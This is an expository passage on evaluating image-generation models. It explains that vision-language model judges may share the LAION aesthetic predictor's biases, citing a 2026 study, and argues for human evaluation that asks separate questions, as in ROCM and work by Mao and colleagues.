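A general-purpose vision-language model can share the LAION predictor's biases, so it may not be an independent judge. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) examined how five such models rate the quality of photographs. It removed the part of each rating that human opinion could explain and found that, for four of the five models, the rest still correlated with the LAION score, at 0.29 to 0.36 on one set of photographs. Their ratings also put too much weight on colourfulness and too little on sharpness. The study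 did not test generated images, so the size of the effect may differ for fine-tuned generators. It is still a reason not to treat agreement between an AI judge and the aesthetic score as two separate confirmations.

Human evaluation remains the best check. *ROCM* had 10 participants compare 300 pairs of images from its own models and from RLCM, an earlier reinforcement learning method. The questions matter as much as the number of participants. Mao and colleagues detected a gain in beauty alongside a loss of quality only because they asked about each separately.
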